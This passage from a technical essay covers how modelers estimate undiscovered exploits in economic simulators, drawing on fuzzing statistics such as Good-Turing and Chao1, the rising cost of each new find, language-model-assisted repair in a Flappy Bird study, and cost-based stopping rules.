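The loop also needs more data as the agent model improves, because the value gaps shrink and smaller gaps are harder to measure. Halving the gap that a trial can detect takes about four times as many participants. If 240 people are enough to detect a gap of 10, a gap of 5 takes about 960 and a gap of 1 takes about 24,000.

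No study of such a loop seems to report how many hours the modelers worked. Participant numbers therefore measure only part of the human effort, and probably the part that is easier to plan for. A modeler can estimate what 240 participants will cost, but can't know in advance whether finding the fault behind an exploit will take an afternoon or a month.

### Estimating what remains undiscovered

Before continuing a search, the modeler would like to know how likely it is to find anything new. In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) uses methods from ecology to answer this question for fuzzing. A biologist who samples insects in a forest can learn about the species missing from the sample by counting those caught only once. If many species have turned up just once, others of similar rarity probably haven't turned up yet.

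The Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed while breaking Enigma codes in the Second World War, makes this precise. If f₁ is the number of things seen exactly once in n runs, then

chance that the next run finds something new ≈ f₁ / n

This is because any of the n completed runs could have come last. That run would have found something new only if no other run had found the same thing, which is true of f₁ of them.

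Suppose 200 planner runs return 12 distinct exploits, 5 of which appear only once. The chance that the next run finds a new exploit is about 5/200, or 2.5%, so the modeler should expect to need about 40 more runs to find one.

This doesn't mean that the planner has already found 97.5% of the exploits. Another estimate from ecology, Chao1, also uses f₂, the number of things seen exactly twice:

total number ≈ number found + ((n − 1) / n) · f₁² / (2f₂)

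If two of the 12 exploits appeared twice, the total is about 18, which leaves about six to find. Each of those would appear in only about one run in 250.

With so few runs, both figures are rough. Böhme cites a proof that the mean squared error of the Good–Turing estimate is less than 1/n. That bound is small for a fuzzer that tries millions of inputs, but with 200 runs it allows a typical error of up to seven percentage points. A standard approximation puts the error in this example nearer 1.5 points. Sorting mistakes also affect the estimate, which drops from 2.5% to 1% if three of the five exploits seen once are really duplicates of common ones.

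Böhme also shows how to use the estimate when a search has found no faults. He ran a fuzzer for a week on libjpeg-turbo, an image-processing library. The library never crashed, but the fuzzer kept finding new paths through the code. After 12 hours, it had tried 63.6 million inputs and taken 447 paths exactly once, so the chance of a new path was about 7 in a million. After 24 hours, the chance was less than 1 in a million. An input that causes a new crash must also take a new path, so the chance of a new path is an upper limit on the chance of a new crash.

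A modeler can sort the planner's policies into kinds before checking whether any are exploits. The chance that the next run returns a new kind of policy is then an upper limit on the chance that it returns a new kind of exploit. This requires no trials, but it works only if the policies within each kind are either all exploits or all sound.

### Where the estimate breaks down

The Good–Turing estimate assumes that every run has the same chance of finding a given exploit, so the modeler shouldn't pool runs with different objectives or search times. Each run also needs its own random starting point. A planner that always starts from the same policy and uses the same random numbers will return the same result in all 200 runs, and the estimate will be zero however many exploits exist.

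A modeler could underestimate the risk of undiscovered errors if the planner starts each run from the best policies of previous runs. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) studied fuzzers that learn from their own finds, which makes a given error more likely to turn up as the search goes on. The standard estimates of the remaining risk were much too low for these fuzzers. An engineer who trusted them might have to continue the search for orders of magnitude longer to bring the risk down to the estimated level.

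Faults that turn up together push the estimate too high instead. In *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, Lee and Böhme (2025) give an example in which the 100th run of a program enters a new region and raises the number of code elements seen once from 4 to 1,021. The Good–Turing estimate divides that number by the number of runs, so it jumps to 10.21, which is impossible for a probability. Lee and Böhme instead count the runs that contain at least one such element. There are 3, so the estimate is 3%. If a single tax schedule exposes several new faults, the modeler should likewise count one run.

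The estimate covers only exploits that this planner can find, and it doesn't show how many others exist. According to Microsoft's *Equation of a Fuzzing Curve*, a sophisticated fuzzer may run for millions of iterations, and the next day someone finds many more bugs with a new five-line fuzzer.

The modeler also has to restart the count after each repair. A repair removes some exploits and may expose or create others, which changes the planner's chances of finding each one. If the first 200 runs after a repair find nothing, the estimate is zero, which is too optimistic. If the true chance were 1.5% per run, 200 runs would still find nothing about one time in 20, so the modeler can rule out only chances above about 1.5% with 95% confidence.

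The modeler therefore has to choose between repairing exploits one at a time and in batches. Repairing each exploit immediately avoids duplicates but leaves too few comparable runs for a useful estimate. Waiting produces a better estimate but leaves more duplicates to sort.

### Does each further exploit cost more to find?

The computation needed to find each new software fault rises steeply. In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) analysed more than four years of processor time spent on nearly 300 programs. Finding the same faults in half the time took twice as many machines. With 512 machines, the average time to find the known faults in one set of programs fell from 5 hours 40 minutes to less than a minute. But finding more faults in the same time took exponentially more machines, so each new fault might require doubling the number of machines.

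They estimated the fuzzers' times on 512 machines by dividing the times recorded on one machine by 512. This assumes that the machines could share their finds without delay, so real machines would take somewhat longer.

The likely cause is that a few faults are very common and many are very rare. Suppose a program has ten faults, and a run finds the first with probability 1/2, the second with probability 1/4, and so on. The tenth has a probability of 1/1,024, so it takes an average of 1,024 runs to find. If each run instead found one of the ten with equal probability, about 29 runs would find them all. Böhme and Falk say that the exponential growth in effort doesn't occur when all faults are equally likely, or when only one is left.

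Planners may not follow the same pattern. A fuzzer tries inputs more or less at random, while a planner searches for policies with high simulated values. A perfect planner would always return the policy with the highest value, so it would reveal only one exploit per round. Running it again or with more computing power would reveal nothing new until the modeler repaired the model. The Good–Turing estimate would be zero in every round, even if many exploits remained.

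Real planners are imperfect, and on a complicated problem the policy they reach depends on where they start. An exploit therefore appears more often when more starting points lead to it. Nobody seems to have measured these frequencies, but if they vary as widely as those of software faults, the exponential growth in work should apply to planners too.

A modeler can check whether new exploits are taking more runs to find by counting the distinct exploits each time the number of runs doubles. Suppose the planner in the example had found 5 exploits after 50 runs, 8 after 100 and 12 after 200. Each doubling adds three or four, the pattern Böhme and Falk found. If it continued, the next three or four exploits would take another 200 runs, and the three or four after that would take another 400.

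The easier remedy is probably to use a different planner. Microsoft argues that twelve different fuzzers running for a month should find more good bugs than one running for a year. This judgment is based on experience, not an experiment, but it fits the Go results, where a separately trained attacker needed little compute to beat the repaired program.

### How far has repair been automated?

The algorithm by Dann and colleagues automates data collection and refitting for neural network simulators. Many economic simulators consist of written rules and named parameters, which a language model could edit directly.

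Zook, Spjut and Tremblay (2025), in *Fly, Fail, Fix*, tested this kind of editing on Flappy Bird, a video game in which the player steers a bird through gaps between pipes. They made five broken versions of the game, for example with pipes that moved too fast or gaps that were too wide. A player trained by reinforcement learning played each version five times. GPT-4.1, a language model that can also read images, then received the results and edited the game's settings to try to make the player pass exactly 10 pipes. This cycle ran nine times.

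The researchers varied what the language model received:

| Information given to the language model | Player's score by the tenth version |
|---|---|
| Settings only | 0 |
| Settings and scores | About 10 |
| Settings and images of play | About 10 |
| Settings, scores and images | About 10 |

The last three did equally well and often reached the target by the fifth version. The language model couldn't repair the game by reading its settings, but succeeded once it had evidence of how the player behaved. It needed only 45 plays for nine edits.

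People still did much of the work. Zook and colleagues chose the target, recorded the relevant behaviour, described what every setting meant and told the language model which settings to leave alone. Small changes to gravity or jump strength often ruined their automated player's performance, although people could still play the game. An automated tester can therefore report a fault that wouldn't trouble real people.

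Repairing an agent model is harder than reaching a target score. Zook and colleagues changed the game until a fixed player behaved as they wanted, whereas a modeler has to change the simulated people until they behave like real ones, so the target must come from real data. An edit that reaches the target can still make the model worse elsewhere. Because a program can produce bad repairs as quickly as good ones, automated editing makes stored tests more important.

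Editing the code gives a language model more freedom, but Zook and colleagues leave that to future work. FactorSim, an earlier system they mention, writes whole video games whose code passes specific tests, but its developers didn't ensure that people could play them. Language models are improving quickly and will probably write better repairs than SocioHack's shallow patches, but they can't replace the trial that shows what real people do.

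### When to stop

A simple rule is to stop searching when new finds become rare enough. *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing* (2024) gives the example of ending a search when it covers fewer than 10 new branches of code in 15 minutes. A fixed limit like this does not account for how much harm the remaining faults could do.

Microsoft's rule takes harm into account: keep searching until finding and managing the next bug costs more than leaving it in, allowing for the chance that it never causes trouble. For a planner, another round is worthwhile if

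c / u + H < q · g

Here c is the cost of one planner run and u is the chance that a run finds a new exploit, so c / u is the expected cost of finding the next one. H is the cost of handling that exploit, including the trial, the repair and the retests. On the other side, g is the value gap, in money, that the modeler expects the next exploit to have, and q is the chance that someone will adopt a policy with that gap if the search stops now.

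Suppose a run costs $5 and has a 2.5% chance of finding a new exploit. Finding the next one costs about $200, and dealing with it costs $12,000, mostly for participants and the modeler's time. If the expected gap is $100,000 and there is a 20% chance that a city adopts such a policy, the expected harm is $20,000, so another round is worthwhile at $12,200. The search should stop when the chance of a new exploit falls below about 1 in 1,600 per run, because finding one then costs more than $8,000.

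In this example, halving the price of computing would save $100 per exploit, while halving the cost of dealing with an exploit would save $6,000. If a trial were so expensive that H exceeded $20,000, exploits wouldn't be worth following up even if the search were free. The modeler would then need cheaper evidence or have to keep the planner close to policies that the existing data cover.

The value gap is hard to predict, but the modeler can start from the gaps of recent exploits. Even a rare exploit can be harmful, because after 200 runs people will usually want the policy with the highest simulated value, and that policy may rely on an exploit that appeared only once.

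The right measure of harm also depends on how people use the model. In the tax example, a government that plans its spending around the forecast will be short by the whole value gap of 10.3. If it uses the model only to choose a rate, it loses 5.6, the difference in real revenue between rates of 0.85 and 0.67.

Microsoft also warns that attackers with more money or stronger motives will search longer than a company that stops when the costs exceed the benefits. Wealthy taxpayers may likewise pay for a more thorough search for loopholes than the modeler can afford, so q should be higher for policies that reward such a search.

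After a repair, the modeler has no reliable value for u. Microsoft suggests a version of the rule that doesn't need u. The modeler subtracts the cost of dealing with an exploit from the expected harm, which leaves $8,000 in the example, and searches until they have spent that much without finding a new exploit. Each new exploit resets the budget. At $5 a run, $8,000 pays for 1,600 runs, which the modeler should divide among several different planners.
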